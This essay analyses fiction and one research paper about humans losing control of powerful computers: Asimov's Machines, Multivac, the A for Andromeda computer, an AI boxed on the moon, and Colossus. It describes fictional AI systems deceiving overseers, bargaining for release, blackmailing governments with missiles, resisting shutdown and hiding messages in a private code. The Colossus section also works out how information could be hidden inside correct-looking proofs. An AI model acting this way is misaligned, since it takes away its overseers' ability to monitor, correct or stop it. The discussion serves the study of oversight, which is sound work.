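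The Machine's reply doesn't help us choose between these theories, because a scheming Machine might refuse to explain itself and a broken one might be unable to. On Silver's second reading, a Machine that had hurt people by accident would be just as unable to answer as one that had hurt them deliberately. Calvin handles a similar problem better in "Evidence", the preceding story. After a political opponent accuses Byerley of being a robot, Calvin watches Byerley eat an apple. She says that this proves nothing, because anyone who could build such a convincing robot would also have enabled it to eat. An observation that two theories predict equally well shouldn't change the odds between them, and she should have said the same about the Machine's reply.

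Having four Machines doesn't help much either, because they don't check one another as independent computers could. Each calculates on the assumption that the other three are correct, so a fault in one would spoil the answers of all four, as Calvin points out.

Susan Calvin's confidence that the Machines mean well rests on the First Law, which has had to survive ten rounds of redesign. Suppose, as an illustration, that each round has a 99% chance of passing the Law on intact. The chance that it survives all ten is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Although 99% sounds like good engineering, it leaves a one in ten chance that the computers running the world have lost their only safeguard, which is far too high. To be 99% sure at the end, people would need about 99.9% reliability in every round.

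The calculation assumes that the rounds are independent, which may be too pessimistic. A brain that obeys the First Law has a strong reason to make sure its successor does too, and may be better at this than any human. But a brain that has lost the Law has no reason to restore it, so a single failure is likely to be permanent. People could check only the brains near the start of the chain. They know the later ones through their behaviour, and a Machine that wanted to keep its position would also have behaved well so far.

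Calvin's argument has a more serious problem. The original Law protects "a human being", but the Machines, as she describes them, deliberately made Vrasayana lose his factory for the good of everyone else. She trusts them because she believes the First Law is still in force, yet her explanation of their actions requires the Law to have changed. She could reply that the change was unavoidable. Almost any decision about a whole economy hurts somebody, and a Machine that took the original wording literally might have burned out like Consolidated's computer. That is a fair point, but it means that nobody chose or examined the new wording, and Calvin learned of it by guessing.

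She admits it is a guess, "based on a lifetime's experience with robots". Earlier that evening she had told Byerley that her methods were virtually useless on the Machines, because they have no personality and leave little room for the Laws to interact. Her experience is with robots she could talk to, and one of those deceived her for five hours.

Byerley could have roughly tested Calvin's theory. If the Machines are removing their enemies, waste should fall once they have gone, but if the Machines are faulty, it will probably keep rising. Waste in the East seems to have grown almost a hundredfold in about ten years. Another ten years at that rate would bring it close to 10% of turnover, enough to cause real shortages, but after one or two years it would still be well under 1%. He could have waited that long without causing real shortages, and meanwhile had people practise running part of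 the economy without the Machines.

An invented case would be a quicker test. He could describe an imaginary economy with imaginary opponents to a Machine and see whether the opponents lost their jobs. But the Machine screens its input for false data, so it would probably detect that the case didn't fit the rest of its data and refuse to answer, as it would with the Iowa temperature.

Calvin's one prediction is that Byerley will run into trouble at every turn if he tries to suppress the Society. This is a weak test of her theory, because a politician who tries to sack some of the most powerful industrialists in the world can expect trouble anyway. It is also unclear why the Machines would stop him from removing people they want removed. She then makes her theory almost impossible to refute by suggesting that people might be happier in a farming society with fewer people and less culture,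 and that in that case the Machines will take them there without telling them. If she is right, even the collapse of industry would not be evidence that the Machines had failed.

### Horrible or wonderful

When Calvin has finished, Byerley says, "How horrible!" She answers, "Perhaps how wonderful!" She argues that humanity never controlled its future, because it was always at the mercy of the weather, the fortunes of war and economic forces that it didn't understand. The Machines understand those forces, and they have ended war. If she is right about them, it is hard to argue that demoting a few executives outweighs those benefits.

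Byerley doesn't answer Calvin's claim that people never had control, but he could have said that people were able to study droughts and recessions, argue about them in public and sometimes do something about them. Unlike droughts and recessions, the Machines identify the people working against them and arrange for those people to lose their jobs.

Asimov probably agreed with Calvin when he wrote the story. In *Nightfall Two*, Asimov (1971) says that he tries to let every character make an honest case but that the characters he likes usually win, and Calvin gets the last word in this story. A reviewer at Asimov Reviews, a site devoted to his work, also considers the Machines benign, because they know what they are doing and provide a better future than people could manage for themselves. The same reviewer dislikes the story's "overall sense of ennui and helplessness", and suggests that the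 Machines must eventually have turned themselves off for humanity's good, because Asimov's later books about the future don't mention them.

A March 2026 essay in Deseret News gives a darker summary, in which the Machines decide that protecting people requires taking control of them. The reader is left to decide whether this is "horrible" or "wonderful". The essay also quotes the bioethicist Wendell Wallach on how hard it would be to apply the First Law. A robot that sees someone with a knife standing over a fallen soldier would have to work out whether the person was an enemy, a civilian or a medic. Judging what is good for humanity as a whole is much harder, and the possibilities Calvin lists include a rigid caste system and complete anarchy.

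Asimov returned to the question in "The Life and Times of Multivac" (1975), where another caring computer runs the world. In the extracts in Creative Computing (1976), one character says that people now live long, secure and happy lives, and another replies, "We live worthlessly now." People may choose any work they like as long as it is unimportant. One character calls the arrangement slavery, and the complaint makes sense even if the computer is neither cruel nor broken.

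I find the sinister reading more persuasive, mainly because Calvin's theory leaves Byerley, the most powerful man in the world, unable to tell whether the Machines are protecting his people, failing them or leading them toward a future they would hate. Calvin tells him that he must take a chance that she is right. He had been about to take away people's rights based on a theory that he hadn't tested either.

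### The machine that got the credit

"The Machine That Won the War" appeared in *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction* in October 1961. Earth has just destroyed its enemy, Deneb, and crowds are cheering Multivac, the giant computer that supposedly planned the victory. Three officials have slipped away from the celebrations to its underground chambers, where they begin to confess.

John Henderson, the chief programmer, supplied Multivac's data. During the second half of the war, the figures on production, resources and manpower became worthless because civilian and military leaders hid their failures and exaggerated their successes. Henderson changed the numbers until they looked right to him. He began by correcting obvious impossibilities, and when nothing terrible happened he grew bolder. By the end he was making up whatever data he needed.

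Max Jablonsky, the chief interpreter, says that Henderson's false data made no difference because Multivac wasn't working properly. His good technicians had left to look after computers in space, and he didn't trust the new components. He had been adjusting the results by intuition. Three times he received a report that someone was using part of the computer without permission. It was Henderson preparing the false data, but Jablonsky never investigated because he had already stopped believing the output.

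Lamar Swift, the head of the government, had never felt sure that Multivac's answers meant what they seemed to mean. The other two had thought he used the reports that Jablonsky sent him to run the war, but he tossed a coin whenever he faced a particularly hard decision.

None of them spoke up at the time. Henderson explains that the whole war effort and public morale depended on Multivac. If he had said the data were bad, Swift could only have disbelieved and replaced him. His silence was reasonable from his position, but it left Jablonsky correcting the output of a computer that was working from made-up data. Each man thought he was the only safeguard. Swift's private doubts at least limited the damage, but because they all kept quiet, nobody knew how well the computer worked.

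The coin is less foolish than it sounds. Swift used it for the hardest decisions, and a decision is often hard because the options look about equally good, so choosing at random does little harm. The enemy also can't predict a coin flip. If Deneb could attack either of two planets and Earth could defend only one, a coin would send the fleet to the right planet half the time, however well the enemy understood Swift. But the coin can't explain a victory. If the war had depended on getting ten such decisions right, the chance of winning by coin flips would have been 1 in 1,024. Earth must have had other advantages, or most of those decisions can't have mattered much.

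Critics disagree about what the joke means. Tearle (2023), in *Summary and Analysis of Isaac Asimov’s ‘The Machine That Won the War’*, points out that the first two confessions seem to favour human intuition over computers, until the coin undermines that reading. He thinks Swift used the coin for the same reason others relied on Multivac, to avoid personal responsibility. The story supports this interpretation, since Swift calls the responsibility unbearable and says that even Multivac couldn't remove its weight. *Analysis of Isaac Asimov’s The Machine That Won the War* (Literariness, 2021) places more emphasis on guilt and human arrogance. Asimov Reviews calls the story fluff, but accepts its point about reading too much into statistics.

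Freedman (2024), in *Dystopian Visions*, is more sympathetic to the two technicians. He writes that he leaves room in his own spreadsheets for the user to adjust the result, because people sometimes need to apply common sense. That is good practice when everyone can see the adjustment. Henderson and Jablonsky hid their adjustments, so nobody could compare the altered result with what Multivac would have recommended, or find out which was better.

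The public knows that a computer directed the war and that the war was won, so it credits the computer. But the victory is no evidence that Multivac is reliable, because none of the decisions tested its own answers to accurate data. The public would have given it the same credit if it had been switched off throughout. This reputation will matter because Multivac is due to resume work in perhaps a week, on the problems of peace. The people who rely on it then will have good reason to think it has already passed a very hard test. The three men who know otherwise are on their way back to the party, and none of them has suggested telling anyone.

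## “A for Andromeda”: building from instructions nobody can vet

Susan Calvin trusts the Machines because people wrote the First Law and she believes it has survived. The scientists in *A for Andromeda*, a 1961 BBC television serial, have no such reason to trust their computer, because its design comes from space and they don't know who sent it or why.

The astronomer Fred Hoyle supplied the plot, and John Elliot of the BBC's script department turned it into seven episodes. They drew an average audience of 9.6 million. The BBC later disposed of its copies, and only one complete episode survives. The book blog Oikofuge credits Elliot with writing the 1962 novel too, although Hoyle's name comes first on the cover.

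### A message in three parts

The story begins in 1970, when Britain depends on America for its defence. A new radio telescope, the most powerful in the world, picks up a repeating signal. John Fleming, one of its designers, works out that the signal contains the design for a computer, a program to run on it and data for the program. In the serial, the signal comes from the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light years away, so it must have been sent long before modern humans existed. According to *Static Connection* (Nicoll, 2018), the novel moves the source to a star in the direction of the constellation Andromeda.

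Oikofuge quotes a scene from the novel in which a government minister asks Fleming whether distant strangers would be likely to send plans for a kind of machine people already have. "It's what happened," Fleming replies. The Minister's doubt is reasonable, and building the machine is a good way to settle it. A misread blueprint would hardly produce a working computer, so once the machine runs, Fleming has strong evidence that he decoded the message correctly, though he has no similar test of whether he should have followed it.

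The government builds the computer at Thorness, an isolated military base in Scotland. Because the message came in three parts, the team could have built the computer and run only its own programs. Britain would then have had an extraordinary machine without running a stranger's instructions. The design itself might still have hidden something dangerous, and it includes two electrical terminals beside the main display that nobody can explain. The team could have left them out to see what stopped working, but it fits them and loads the rest of the message.

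### Useful for what?

The computer learns the chemical and genetic basis of life on Earth by asking questions, then prints instructions for making a living cell. Madeleine Dawnay, a biologist, follows them successfully. She later grows a creature with one huge eye, and the staff call it Cyclops. Her success shows that the instructions work, but it doesn't explain why a computer would want a living creature.

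Fleming is already nervous. In the *Radio Times* synopsis reproduced in BFI's *The Murderer*, a catalogue entry for the fifth episode, he goes against his better judgement and suggests a direct electrical link between Cyclops and the computer. The computer, trying to learn more about humanity, then compels an assistant named Christine to hold a terminal, and the shock kills her. An online synopsis, also titled *A for Andromeda*, adds that her death is treated as an accident.

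The next instructions describe a human embryo, which grows within months into a woman who looks just like Christine apart from her hair colour. The resemblance should have made the staff ask again how Christine died, because an ordinary electrical accident doesn't explain how the computer obtained a description of her body. Instead, they name the woman Andromeda and put her to work.

Andromeda makes the computer much easier to deal with, because officials can talk to a person instead of reading a printout. But the computer controls her, so her assurances give them no independent check on it.

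The machine then has a chance to be useful when a foreign power begins flying missiles over Britain that nobody can shoot down. Headhunter's Holosuite's *A for Andromeda* summarises the sixth episode, in which the American general Vandenberg explains that the flights are meant to show the world that the West cannot respond. Andromeda helps design an interceptor that destroys one of the missiles, and the flights stop. An enzyme that heals damaged tissue comes next. She first needs it for her own hands, which the computer has burned as a punishment.

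Both products pass a fair test. The missile comes down and the burns heal. Laplace's rule of succession could turn this record into a probability that the next product will work, but that probability would not reveal what the machine is trying to achieve, because a hostile machine that needs people to keep it running also has good reason to give them things that work.

The interceptor may be mild evidence that the machine is hostile. Suppose the officials initially see a 90% chance that it is friendly and a 10% chance that it is hostile. A hostile machine would certainly supply a working weapon to win their confidence. A friendly one might refuse to arm strangers, so its chance of supplying the weapon might be 50%. When the interceptor works, the probability that the machine is hostile rises to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.45), or about 18%. These figures are invented, but the probability rises whenever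 a hostile machine is more likely than a friendly one to deliver what its owners want.

The enzyme also shows that a successful test covers only the version tested. Fleming persuades Dawnay to enter a program that tells the computer Andromeda is dead. Andromeda discovers the trick and reverses it, and the computer retaliates by altering the enzyme's formula. Dawnay and her assistants fall seriously ill, and in the online synopsis some of the laboratory staff die. Fleming works out an antidote in time to save Dawnay. The earlier tests were sound, but the formula had changed since then. This attack would have failed if the laboratory had kept to the formula it had tested.

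The false report was a dangerous trick, but it tested the machine's purpose better than anything else at Thorness. An adviser whose purpose was to help people might have been confused by the report or asked about it, but it would not have poisoned the staff. A test of purpose needs a situation in which a friendly machine and a hostile one would behave differently, and both would have shot down somebody else's missile.

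### The people who want to keep it

Fleming wants to destroy the machine, and by the end Dawnay, the project leader Ernst Reinhart and the security agent Judy Adamson agree with him. He is right to be suspicious but not very good at persuading people. Sci Fi Freak Site's *A for Andromeda* complains that he warns about everything so constantly that the audience stops listening almost as soon as the authorities do. An official who hears the same alarm about every output can't tell which one is dangerous. Fleming needed to say in advance what a hostile machine would do that a friendly one wouldn't, and then show the officials what this machine did.

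The government has a stronger case than Fleming allows. Foreign missiles are passing overhead, and refusing the interceptor would leave Britain exposed. Under the break-even rule, the more harm refusal would do, the less confidence anyone needs before using an output. But this argument applies only to the interceptor. The government could have had its own engineers review the missile's design, then built it and switched off the computer. Instead, it decides to use Andromeda for industry as well, and SF Encyclopedia's *A for Andromeda* describes the military taking over the project.

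Vineyard (2022), in *A for Andromeda [and] Andromeda Breakthrough*, thinks the Prime Minister and the generals see the machine only as a way to restore Britain's lost glories. Nicoll is harsher, joking that the novel's politicians might accept the extermination of humanity if it came after their own deaths. But people who gain from a machine while others bear the losses will accept a much lower chance that it is safe.

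A commercial cartel called Intel (the real chip company took the name in 1968) also wants the machine's products. Its representative, Kaufmann, has been buying secrets from Dennis Bridger, Fleming's partner on the telescope, and Intel's people have tried to kill Adamson. The government later sells Kaufmann the rights to the healing enzyme, a deal Sci Fi Freak Site calls "chillingly plausible". Isolation and secrecy limit who can see the computer, but missiles and medicines are meant to leave the base, and the sale suggests that the government may not keep them contained.

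### One safe and one axe

For security, the authorities keep no copies of the design away from Thorness. The message is in a guarded safe, and neither Fleming nor Adamson has the key. After the computer tries to make Andromeda kill him, Fleming talks his way into the computer room and takes an axe to the machine, which Leinster's repairman only talked about doing to his.

The axe alone would not have been enough, because the government could have built another computer from the papers in the safe. Andromeda, now free of the machine's control, opens the safe and burns them. She and Fleming escape to a nearby island, where she falls into a deep pool in a cave and appears to drown. Soldiers take Fleming back to the base. The novel ends the same way, but Nicoll reports that its Andromeda openly tells Fleming beforehand that the computer means to replace humanity, since she thinks nobody can stop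 it. In the serial she confesses only after failing to kill him. A 2006 television remake ends differently and, according to Vineyard, leaves no room for the sequel.

Burning the papers makes sense only because the signal has stopped by then. While it was still repeating, anyone with a good enough telescope could have recorded it again. Even so, the characters have good reason to doubt that "there are no other copies". They know that Bridger was selling the project's secrets before he fell to his death from a cliff while running from Adamson, but nobody seems to ask what he had already sold.

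In the sequel, *The Andromeda Breakthrough* (1962), the British government loses interest in Fleming and Andromeda, who has survived, because it believes that the machine and the code are gone, according to the television site The Silver Scream. The cartel Intel kidnaps them and takes them to Azaran, a small Middle Eastern country where it has built a second computer from the information Bridger stole. Dawnay is already there, trying to help the poor country grow more food. Her motive is much better than the cartel's, and it gives Azaran's rulers another reason to keep the computer.

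Each extra copy makes destruction less likely to succeed. If a searcher has a 95% chance of finding and destroying any given copy, the chance of destroying all ten of ten copies is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A searcher who doesn't know how many copies there are also can't tell when the job is finished. Destruction also changes who has the machine. Fleming destroyed the British government's copy, so the only one left belonged to people who had tried to kill his colleagues.

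Meanwhile, the weather has been getting worse because an organism that Dawnay made from the message's instructions is changing the atmosphere. According to the publisher's description of the novel, reproduced by Risingshadow, the computer's achievements "had masked one small formula". Smashing the computer had not removed the danger, because one of its products was already loose. Dawnay eventually makes a second organism that destroys the first.

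Fleming also learns why the message was sent and finds a way to bring the machine under human control. Oikofuge considers the new account of the machine's motives an unconvincing twist. If the reader accepts that account, Fleming was wrong to think that taking an axe to the computer at Thorness was the only answer, though nobody there knew of another.

The same decision turns out differently in other writers' stories. In Carl Sagan's novel *Contact* (1985), people build a machine from a radio message without knowing what it does, and it carries a crew safely across the galaxy and back. They start with much the same evidence as the builders in *A for Andromeda*. Stanisław Lem imagined a signal that scientists never decode, and Vernor Vinge imagined an archive whose finders follow its recipes to disaster.

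### A computer in a box on the moon

More than half a century later, the astronomer Michael Hippke and the physicist John Learned seriously considered a similar danger in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (2018). They argue that nobody can be certain a complex message from space is safe, and point out that sending a malicious message would take fewer resources than sending battleships.

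A simple message is fairly easy to handle. In 2017 an astronomer published a practice message of 1,902,341 ones and zeros, which form black-and-white pictures when arranged correctly. People can print such pictures and study them on paper, where they can't infect a computer. The pictures might still cause panic, for example if they contained a threat to blow up the sun.

A long message is different because people need a computer to read it. It may contain equations or large diagrams, and even the language mathematicians use to typeset equations is a full programming language that could carry a virus. A sender might also compress the message to save time, and the instructions for expanding it would be a program. A person working at the pace of the clerk who checked ENIAC's additions by hand would need about 950 years to get through a billion instructions. The reader therefore has to run the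 sender's code before knowing what the message says.

Reading the code first might not help. In a 2006 paper quoted in Centauri Dreams' *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006), the physicist Richard Carrigan had already warned that a message "can easily be so large" that its purpose would not be apparent. There is also a deeper obstacle, which Hippke and Learned don't rely on. Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Programmers can still prove useful things about particular programs, but they have to state exactly what they want to prove, and nobody has an exact statement of "this program will not harm humanity".

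Hippke and Learned use an extreme case to test Carrigan's proposal to study messages on isolated computers. The senders of a message say that they are friends and that it contains a galactic library in the form of an artificial intelligence, which will learn human languages and answer questions. A small government group runs the AI in a box on the moon, with remote-controlled fusion bombs ready to destroy it.

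The group has to talk to the prisoner, or there would be no point in running it. The prisoner offers a cure for cancer in return for 10% more computing capacity. Hippke and Learned think accepting would appear rational, but the trade has no obvious stopping point. The cure might turn out to be a blueprint for tiny robots that nobody understands. The prisoner might offer one night to save a guard's dying daughter, or say that the box causes it terrible pain. If that claim leaked, a religious movement or a majority of voters might demand its release.

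This is close to what happens at Thorness, except that the people there are much less careful. Each useful product gives the computer more influence and makes people want to keep it running, and a bomb offers little protection if the people controlling it don't want to set it off.

Hippke and Learned conclude that if the prisoner has any chance of escaping in each period, it will eventually be free. That is true if the chance stays the same and the experiment never ends. At 0.1% a year, escape becomes more likely than not after about 700 years. But a group that destroyed the box after ten years would face a total risk of about 1%. Even in an endless experiment, escape isn't inevitable if the guards learn quickly enough. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total never reaches 2%.

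So the argument is weaker against a short experiment than against permanent confinement. But a group that has a cure for cancer may not end the experiment on time. A time limit also does nothing about products that have already left the box, such as Dawnay's organism. The group could accept only answers that people can check, like the factors of a large number, but that would exclude most of what made the library attractive.

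### Read it anyway?

The paper's abstract states that complex messages "would need to be destroyed in the risk averse case", but the paper ends by recommending the opposite. Hippke and Learned believe that the risk is very small and the possible benefit very large, so they "strongly encourage" people to read an incoming message. They also advise people not to put computer code in their own messages to the stars. The advice to read messages is consistent with the abstract, because the paper's title concerns certainty and nobody can be certain that a new medicine is safe either. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which makes a broader argument about AI, quotes the abstract's warning.

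In Universe Today's *If We Receive a Message From Aliens, Should We Delete it*, Hippke asked whether people would accept a 1% risk of dying for a 99% chance of a cure for every disease. If that means a 1% chance that everyone dies at once, the expected death toll is about 80 million. Disease kills more than 50 million people a year, so a cure would prevent that many deaths in under two years. But this calculation leaves out everyone who would have been born later, and nobody knows whether 1% is the right figure. In the same article, Learned sees no compelling reason to assume that aliens would be kind.

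Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute, which searches for signals from other civilisations, doubts that a message could do much damage. In *Scientists say space aliens could hack our planet* (2018), he points out that a virus has to suit the computer it attacks. Aliens more than 40 light years away would not yet know that people had personal computers, let alone which operating system to target. Turchin reports in *Risks of downloading alien AI via SETI search* that programmers had made a similar objection to Carrigan.

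The objection works well against a virus that has to break into an unfamiliar computer, but not against the message in *A for Andromeda*, because Fleming's team builds a computer to suit the program. Hippke and Learned's galactic library also comes with instructions for running it. The senders don't need to know anything about human computers if the people who receive the message are willing to follow its instructions.

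Shostak adds that today's receivers average incoming signals over seconds or minutes, which would turn any message into "digital goo". That protects people only until they find a signal, because they will then want to know what it says and build a receiver that can record it. He is more persuasive in his last point, that a real message might be as hard for people to understand as a digital television signal would have been for the radio pioneer Guglielmo Marconi.

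Cooper (2026), in *Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse*, also favours reading the message, and compares the risk to crossing a road. The comparison is too comforting, because people have crossed roads billions of times and know roughly how often it goes wrong, while nobody has ever read a message from space. A road accident also harms only the people nearby, whereas a malicious message could kill everyone.

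The astronomer Michael Garrett led the group that prepared the 2026 version of scientists' agreed principles for handling a detection. In *Beyond the Beacon*, Garrett (2026) is more measured than Hippke and Learned and thinks secrecy is riskier than openness. He worries more about governments and companies racing to exploit a message, and notes that earlier work on the politics of a detection mostly overlooked the companies. Hoyle and Elliot included one in *A for Andromeda* in 1961.

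Garrett accepts that nobody can take back a message after releasing it, but it may be impossible to keep one secret. Other observatories need a signal's details to confirm that it is real, and the 2026 principles recommend storing the data in more than one place. In a recent exercise, *A Sign in Space*, an artist's team transmitted an invented alien message and released it to the public. Volunteers extracted it within days but took another year to discover that it contained a picture of amino acids. If a real message took as long to decode, copies would be all over the world before anyone knew whether to destroy them.

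## “Colossus”: two computers and a language nobody can read

In *Colossus*, a 1966 novel by the British writer D. F. Jones, the United States of North America puts a computer in charge of its nuclear missiles. The builders seal it inside the Rocky Mountains so that nobody can talk their way in and take an axe to it, as Fleming did at Thorness. They also give up any means of switching it off. The computer shares its name with Bletchley Park's code-breaking machine. Joseph Sargent's film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) keeps most of the plot but changes the country to the United States.

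### A computer that nobody can touch

In both the novel and the film, Charles Forbin designs the computer. The computer watches for an attack and decides by itself whether to launch. In the film it has its own nuclear reactor, and a moat of radiation surrounds it. The public learns about it only once it is running. Kirkus Reviews quotes the novel's President telling the world that since eight o'clock that morning its defence "has been the responsibility of a machine".

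The government expects a computer without emotions to judge better than people would, because a frightened president with a few minutes to decide might start a war over a false alarm. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Colossus, the Forbin Project* calls the machine emotionless and arrogant, in contrast to the neurotic computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

The missing off switch also makes sense as part of nuclear deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. The threat works only if the enemy believes it. Once an attack has destroyed Washington, firing back saves nobody there, so an enemy might hope that the surviving leaders would hold back. Without an off switch, those leaders cannot stop Colossus from retaliating. Adding one would revive the enemy's hope and give spies something to look for.

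In Stanley Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), which Franklin discusses alongside *Colossus*, an automatic Soviet weapon ends civilisation after an American attack that nobody can call back. The weapon deters no one because the Soviet leaders haven't announced it yet. The President in *Colossus* avoids that mistake by telling everyone about the computer.

But all of this assumes that the machine will do what its designers intended. A seal keeps out engineers trying to repair the machine as well as saboteurs, so it is worth having only if sabotage is a bigger danger than a design mistake. That might be true of a computer that has run for years, but Colossus is the first of its kind, and the first version of a large program nearly always contains mistakes. Before sealing the computer, the government could have left officers in charge of the missiles for a few years and compared their decisions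 with the computer's.

It could also have kept a way in that was hard to abuse. For example, five people in different cities could each have held a key, with any three keys able to open the mountain. If each holder had an independent 5% chance of turning traitor, there would be about a 0.1% chance that three or more did. This would weaken the deterrent very little, because three people from different cities would struggle to reach a mountain in Colorado in the half hour a missile takes to arrive from the Soviet Union.

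### "There is another system"

Colossus's first message is that there is another system. The President asks the Soviet ambassador, who confirms that the Soviet Union is about to switch on a defence computer called Guardian. The CIA had seen signs of a large project without knowing what it was. The film's Defense Secretary is pleased to get "bonuses like that", and Forbin says that if his staff find no faults, the computer is even better than they thought.

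Forbin should have been more worried by the message, because he had recently told the press that Colossus could not initiate new thought. The message was correct, but it showed that he didn't know what the machine he had designed could do, and the decision to seal it had depended on his knowing.

Forbin orders a standard test that should take more than 1,100 seconds. It finishes in 6.45, about 170 times faster, and he tells the President that the computer's power has increased roughly 200-fold. But a test can finish early either because the machine is faster or because it skipped most of the test and printed the expected result. Forbin can't go into the mountain to check, so he has to rely on the machine's output. He also mentions that the part that simulates human learning isn't working as expected, but says he has no complaints as long as it sticks to its task. Fehlinger (2001), in *Colossus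 and the Singularity*, thinks this report could almost count as lying to the President.

Meanwhile Colossus has ordered its staff to connect it to Guardian. They accuse one another of a practical joke and ignore the order. When nothing has happened half an hour later, they laugh with relief. Forbin then persuades the President to provide the link anyway, because they can learn about the Soviet computer by watching. The Soviet government also agrees to the link.

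### From the multiplication table to a private code

Colossus begins by sending the multiplication table. Polster and Ross's *Mathematics Goes to the Movies*, a collection of mathematical scenes from films, transcribes the phone call in which the head of the CIA asks Forbin whether this is the computer's sense of humour, and Forbin asks whether multiplication is classified this year. At this stage, anyone who reads the messages can see that they contain no military secrets.

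Within an hour Colossus has reached calculus, which the scientists recognise although it looks "different". Soon it is sending mathematics that is new to all of them. Fisher, one of the programmers, says the work is beyond the knowledge of any human being. Forbin disagrees, because they can go back and analyse the printout.

Colossus builds up its mathematics from the multiplication table, so a patient reader could start from something familiar and follow it step by step. After a few hours with the printout, Forbin's staff find a new statement about gravitation and a confirmation of Arthur Eddington's theory of the expanding universe. These are harder to check than the mathematics because a claim about gravity also has to agree with measurements, and the printout can include those only if somebody has already made them.

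The pace is a bigger problem. One programmer compares fifteen seconds of the traffic to five years at Caltech. Taken literally, that is 1,200 years of study for every hour of traffic. Dividing the pages among a thousand mathematicians wouldn't reduce that to a little over a year, because the later pages depend on the earlier ones.

Guardian starts to reply, and soon the two computers are exchanging messages in a code of their own that no human can interpret. The staff can still print the messages, but Forbin's plan to analyse them later no longer works.

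People lost the ability to check the traffic at different times, depending on what they wanted to know. They could check whether the mathematics was correct until the private code began, because a proof can be checked long after it is sent. Checking for secrets is more urgent, because a secret found in the printout a month later has already reached Moscow. People could probably have read a message in time to stop it only during the first hour, while Colossus was still working through school mathematics.

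A slower link, with a person approving every message, would have kept that ability, because that person would have stopped the first line of private code. The computers might have objected, and the governments would have learned less about each other's machines. Nobody suggests such a link, although the best time to set conditions was before the computers were connected.

Even approved messages could hide information, because the same proof can be written in many ways. If Colossus chose among 1,024 equally good ways of writing each line, each choice would carry ten binary digits of information, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A hundred lines would carry 1,000 digits, enough for 125 letters at eight digits each, which could give the location of a missile base. The reader would see only correct mathematics. The computers would first have to agree on how to read the choices, which is difficult with someone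 watching but perhaps easier for two machines that reason alike.

Notation that humans can read is slow, so even two machines with a harmless interest in physics would have a reason to switch to a private code. The switch therefore doesn't show that the computers are plotting. But once they have switched, people can't get any more evidence from the messages about whether they are.

### Cutting the line

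The President and the Soviet leader decide to cut the link. They fear that the computers are trading military secrets, which can't be taken back, and that every extra minute could make things worse. Colossus had also dropped its first order without punishing anyone.

The case for worrying about secrets is weaker than it looks. The computers work so fast that Colossus could have sent anything important before the leaders finished discussing the risk. The Soviet government can't read the code either, so it would learn American secrets only if Guardian passed them on.

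Both chief scientists oppose cutting the link. In the film, Forbin's Soviet counterpart, Kuprin, warns that dropping the lines "could be very dangerous", and Forbin can only hope that the machines won't be too disappointed. The scientists don't understand the computers' messages any better than the politicians do, but they object because the computers control the missiles.

By the break-even rule, if leaving the link open does no harm and retaliation would do 99 times as much harm as a successful cut would do good, the leaders should cut it only if they are more than 99% sure that the computers will accept. Their only evidence is the one order that Colossus dropped. Laplace's rule gives a probability of 2/3 after one success in one trial. Even that is generous, because cutting the link would take something away from the computers, which is different from being slow to provide it.

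The threshold falls if the open link is doing harm, and 2/3 would be enough if the harm were great enough. The right decision therefore depends on how much harm the traffic was doing, which nobody could judge because nobody could read it.

The computers demand the link back, but the leaders refuse. In the film, Colossus launches a missile at a Siberian oil refinery while the President is telling it off, and Guardian launches one at an air base in Texas. The leaders restore the link, and Colossus shoots down the missile heading for Texas, but the other missile destroys the refinery and the town around it. The Soviet government tells the public that a meteorite hit the town. The Americans say a test missile veered off course and they destroyed it.

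The leaders have very little choice by the time they give in. Only the computers can stop the missiles in flight, and the computers have plenty more to launch. Refusing to reconnect them would mean losing cities without anyone gaining control of the weapons, while reconnecting them would expose some secrets that have probably leaked already. Colossus is now using deterrence on its owners. They built a machine whose threats an enemy would have to believe, because nobody could make it back down, and now they have to believe its threats too.

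Fehlinger points out that all the violence in the film follows some human provocation. The order of events is right, but calling the human acts provocations means accepting Colossus's view of what counts as one. The people of the Siberian town had done nothing to Colossus, and neither leader attacked anyone by disconnecting a line.

### Trying to get back in

The seal keeps people from reaching the computer's circuits. They can still type messages to it, run programs on it and service its missiles, and they try to use all three.

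Forbin and Kuprin meet secretly in Rome to discuss how to shut the computers down, but Colossus finds out. The computers consider Kuprin redundant and threaten Moscow with a missile unless he is killed, so Soviet agents kill him. Colossus then puts Forbin under constant surveillance. He pretends that his colleague Cleo Markham is his mistress, and Colossus agrees to leave them alone in the bedroom, where she passes messages between him and the others. Fehlinger notices that the light on the bedroom camera goes out, which suggests that Colossus is keeping its promise, but Forbin can't use the light to check because Colossus controls it.

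Fisher and another programmer, Johnson, try to overload the computer with an altered version of an ordinary test program. The attempt fails, and Colossus has them shot outside their workplace and orders that their bodies stay there for 24 hours, in front of its cameras.

The most promising plan is to replace the missiles' detonators with fakes during routine maintenance, which would take three years. When Colossus orders the missiles retargeted at countries it doesn't yet control, the technicians can work much faster. But every replacement has to go unnoticed. If there are 1,000 missiles and each replacement has a 99.9% chance of going unnoticed, the chance that all of them do is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Replacing most of the detonators isn't enough, since Colossus could still destroy ten cities with ten working missiles.

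Colossus notices the plan but waits for a useful moment to mention it, which comes when it is addressing the whole world. Until then, the plan seems to be going well, because a computer that had noticed nothing would also say nothing.

Before the handover, any of these jobs would have been ordinary engineering. Forbin's staff could have loaded a program to see whether it stopped the computer and, if it failed, tried another the next day. Afterwards they need to hide the work from a machine that watches them, and a failed attempt gets people killed. They also have no spare Colossus to practise on.

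### A comment on deterrence?

Critics have connected the story with several fears of its time. SFFWorld's *Colossus by D. F. Jones* relates it to Cold War anxieties. Franklin groups the novel with other 1960s stories of computers that take over, including Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which the American, Russian and Chinese war computers merge and kill all but five people. A University of Southern California web essay on the film emphasises networks, noting that it was released a few months after the first connection on ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. That may explain how audiences took the film, but Jones had published the novel three years before ARPANET's first connection.

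Fehlinger prefers to take the computer at face value, as a machine that improves itself and uses each improvement to make the next, though he expects most film critics to see a parable of Cold War paranoia or a metaphor for bureaucracy. The film supports his reading, since Colossus speeds up on its first day and later sends out designs for a larger successor.

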